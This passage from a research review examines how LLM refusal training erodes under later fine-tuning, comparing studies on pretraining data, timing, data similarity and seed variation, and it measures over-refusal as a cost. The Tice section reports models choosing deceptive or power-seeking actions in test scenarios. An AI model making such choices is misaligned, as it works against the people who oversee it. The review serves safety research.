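The middle result is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points across seeds. When the researchers instead shortened the window at the 49-billion-token checkpoint, a window of 50 million tokens (about 0.1%) still had a clear effect, but one of 5 million had almost none. A few hundred million tokens of safety text at the end of a multitrillion-token pretraining run would therefore probably have little effect on refusal erosion.

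### Other kinds of further training

The same difference appeared with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes highly rewarded ones more likely. The researchers rewarded the models only for correct answers to arithmetic problems. The two tasks were finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers and Countdown, which requires combining several numbers to reach a target. The table compares refusal erosion in these experiments with the results from DPO.

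| Further training | Web text | Safety text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on UltraFeedback | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |
| DPO on human votes from Chatbot Arena | 9.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 | 10.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, Countdown | 18.2 | 10.5 | 7.7 |
| DPO on UltraFeedback, Pythia-1B | 25.3 | 10.5 | 14.8 |

The web-text and safety-text models learned the arithmetic equally well, reaching 59.4% and 58.7% accuracy on common divisors and about 40% each on Countdown. Greater learning therefore doesn't explain why the web-text model lost more of its refusal behavior. The smaller losses with Chatbot Arena may be due to shorter training, about 160 steps instead of 469.

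The effect appears in Pythia as well as Olmo, but the Pythia comparison is less clean. After SFT, the Pythia safety-text model refused 79.6% of harmful requests and the web-text model refused 84.3%. After DPO, the safety-text model refused more than the web-text model, at 69.1% compared with 59.0%.

### The cost in over-refusal

The Olmo safety-text model also kept more of its refusals of harmless requests. Its refusal rate fell 13.5 points less than the web-text model's on OR-Bench's hard but harmless requests and 11.3 points less on its toxic ones, so it had become no better at telling toxic requests from harmless ones. WildGuard's ratings showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' replies were, and the safety-text model scored 0.9 points lower on average across four tests of general ability.

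Over-refusal may not have to increase, since the two Pythia models both refused about 38% of the hard OR-Bench requests after DPO. The results are good evidence that models with equal refusal rates can respond differently to further training, but much weaker evidence that ending pretraining with safety text makes a model safer to use.

### Base models made safer in pretraining

Maini and colleagues changed much more of the pretraining data. They rewrote harmful web pages to explain the risks, turned the worst ones into dialogues with refusals, and added moral lessons. They also put a warning marker at random points in harmful passages. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models, tuned them on ordinary conversations and safety data, and then trained them on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The table gives harmful compliance at each stage.

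| Stage | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 11% |
| After safety tuning | near zero | near zero |
| After mathematics training | 38.8% | 8.4% |

The paper's main result is a drop in harmful compliance from 38.8% to 8.4%. The abstract does not state the training stage at which compliance was measured, but a later breakdown shows that 38.8% is the standard model's rate after mathematics training. The figures therefore measure how well refusal survived further training, not how often the base models or the newly safety-tuned models complied.

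The base models' rates come from the completion prompts in JB-Completions and the later rates come from ordinary harmful requests in AdvBench, HarmBench and two other benchmarks, so they are not directly comparable. The rate after safety tuning is also unclear, because the paper describes it as near zero for all models but also reports that the standard model's rate nearly quadrupled during mathematics training, which would mean it started at about 10%.

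Some of the apparent equality after safety tuning could be a floor effect, in which case mathematics training exposed a difference that was already there. If safety tuning mainly changes the first few words of a reply, a small change to those words could bring back the base model's behavior.

The breakdown shows how much each change to pretraining contributed. All rates are from after mathematics training.

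| Pretraining data | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| Standard | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten harmful pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning markers | about 8% |

Removing harmful pages without replacing them made refusal less durable. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it.

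The fall from 38.8% to 20.0% is the clearest result because those models had identical safety tuning. For the models pretrained with warning markers, the researchers also put markers in a small part of the tuning data. The markers were designed for a text-generation method that drops continuations likely to lead to a marker, so some of the remaining improvement may depend on how the model is used. Adding the markers only during tuning left compliance at about 30% after mathematics training.

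Li and colleagues later tested the released safety-pretrained model alongside two of their own, and all three complied with almost no direct harmful requests. One of their own models had learned in pretraining and SFT to write a short safety verdict after each passage. After mathematics training, its compliance with harmful requests rose to 20.75%. Compliance stayed near zero when the researchers both mixed about 30 of its original SFT examples into the mathematics data and changed the prompt format so that every reply began with a verdict.

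A version that learned to write verdicts only during SFT was also robust to mathematics training when it had the same aids. Refusal can therefore survive this kind of training without changes to pretraining, at least if the developer controls the later training and the prompt.

### When safety data enter pretraining

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when the same kinds of safety data first appeared. They started the models on only safe web pages and added the safety data after 0%, 20% or 60% of the 600 billion pretraining tokens, or never. They tested the models at the same three stages as Maini and colleagues.

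With ordinary text generation, the base models that received safety data from 20% or 60% onward complied least, and the one that never received any complied most. Starting partway through also gave the best results after safety tuning. The differences were clearest after mathematics training, when starting at 20% worked best. With the generation method that uses warning markers, starting from the beginning was best at all three stages.

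Here, as in the results of Maini and colleagues, mathematics training made differences between the tuned models easier to see. But the tuned models already differed somewhat, so they were not a matched set like the Olmo models.

Sam and colleagues' results need not conflict with the Olmo order test either, where safety text had to come last. In their experiment, safety data stayed in pretraining until the end once it was introduced, so every model that received it also received it in the final stretch. The experiment therefore compares different starting points for safety data, not early exposure with late exposure.

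Models that started safety training earlier also saw more safety data in total. Sam and colleagues argue that the amount alone can't explain the results, because more safety data did not consistently make models safer. Their argument is reasonable, but the error bars only measure variation across repeated samples of replies, so they don't show how much a second pretraining run would differ. The more durable refusal did not seem to come from general caution, since models that received safety data from 0% or 20% of pretraining onward answered harmless Alpaca requests slightly more often.

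### Differences beyond refusal

Identical tuning can also leave differences in behavior other than refusal. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) gave models with 6.9 billion weights scenarios involving behavior such as deception and seeking power, each with one acceptable and one misaligned action. One model's pretraining data included about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems chose the acceptable action. After both models went through identical SFT and DPO and were given a system prompt encouraging good behavior, this model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for a model pretrained without those documents.

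The models already differed as base models, at 9% and 45%, so this shows that a difference can survive tuning but not that matched models can diverge. The synthetic documents described situations like those in the test questions, averaging nearly 3,000 documents per question, but among the base models the effect extended to questions without matching documents, where the rates were 6% and 40%.

A base model that made more misaligned choices than another sometimes made fewer after tuning. Training on synthetic documents about misbehaving AI systems raised the base model's rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51%. After SFT and DPO, however, that model made misaligned choices less often than the one trained without those documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that training may correct a behavior more easily when the model represents it clearly. They trained each model only once, so chance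 could also have contributed to the reversal.

Their results on timing partly agree with the Olmo study. When the good-behavior documents were added only at the end of base-model training, the tuned model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents were present throughout. The late addition contained about 500 million synthetic tokens, or about 0.09% of the tokens the model had already trained on. So an amount of data that had an uncertain effect on how much Olmo's refusals eroded can have a large effect on another behavior, at least when the documents closely match the test.

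### Similarity between safety data and later data

In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) kept the base model fixed and varied the safety data. They tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B on 52,000 ordinary conversations and up to about 7,700 safety examples. They then trained it on either 52,000 Alpaca examples or SAMSum, a set of 16,000 chat conversations with summaries.

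The researchers compared safety examples with examples from the later task by calculating the cosine similarity between the model's internal states at the last token of each example. They built safety sets from the most similar examples, the least similar ones and a random draw. The table gives the share of replies to harmful requests that a classifier judged unsafe.

| Safety examples | Before later training | After Alpaca | After SAMSum |
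|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 55.3% | 55.7% |
| 1,000 most similar | 21.7% | 48.3% | 55.0% |
| 1,000 random | 21.7% | 56.3% | 48.7% |
| 1,000 least similar | 21.3% | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| 5,000 most similar | 7.0% | 44.7% | 39.0% |
| 5,000 random | 6.7% | 41.3% | 36.7% |
| 5,000 least similar | 6.7% | 39.7% | 35.7% |
| All 7,700 | 3.3% | 32.3% | 29.7% |

Before the later training, the choice of examples made almost no difference. Afterward, the least similar examples gave better protection than the most similar ones in all four comparisons, by 3 to 7 points. For Llama-2-13B, they also did better in all four comparisons, by 4 to 10 points, although some of its models already differed before the later training. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that refusal learned from a narrow set of similar examples is easier to overwrite. The evidence for a steady trend is weaker, because randomly chosen examples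 sometimes gave worse protection than the most similar ones.

The number of safety examples mattered more. After tuning on 1,000 of them, Llama-2-7B gave far fewer unsafe replies than with none, but further training on Alpaca removed most or all of that advantage. With all 7,700, it kept a clear advantage, though unsafe replies still rose from 3.3% to 32.3%. A low rate of unsafe replies immediately after tuning on a modest safety set is therefore weak evidence that the model will keep refusing after further training.

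Adding safety demonstrations to the later data considerably reduced unsafe replies. When Bianchi and colleagues' demonstrations made up 3% of the SAMSum data, the models with 5,000 original safety examples gave 2% to 4.3% unsafe replies. With Alpaca, the rates were 17% to 28%, still well below those without the added demonstrations.

### Variation between training runs

Even the same model can end up with different compliance rates after repeated runs of the same training. Fraser and colleagues tested this with 150 saved versions of models based on Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. They trained the models with five random seeds on 14,624 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, after removing anything related to safety. They saved each model after every pass through the data and measured its compliance with 440 SORRY-Bench requests.

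Harmful compliance rose in every combination of model and dataset. It varied most across seeds for Llama after four passes through Dolly, ranging from 73% to 82%. Both training and the random sampling of replies contributed to this range. With more passes, compliance either stayed at its higher level or kept rising.

The paper calls the two starting models instruction-tuned but links to the base versions. If the researchers used those, they measured the loss of refusals that the base models already had, not of refusals learned in safety tuning. Either way, a range of 9 points is larger than most of the differences Hsiung and colleagues found between similar and dissimilar safety data. It is also slightly larger than the 8.2-point difference between the Olmo web-text and safety-text models, but that difference is an average over three seeds and varied little between them.

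Fraser and colleagues also tested whether the new data or the training process itself caused the loss. They kept the Alpaca and Dolly questions but replaced the answers with ones Llama had written before the training. Compliance was then much lower than after training on the original answers, and one pass through the Dolly version even lowered compliance slightly from its starting level. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from learning answers unlike the model's own. Hsiung and colleagues' finding that similarity can be harmful is compatible with this, because they compared the later data with the safety examples, not with what the model would have written.
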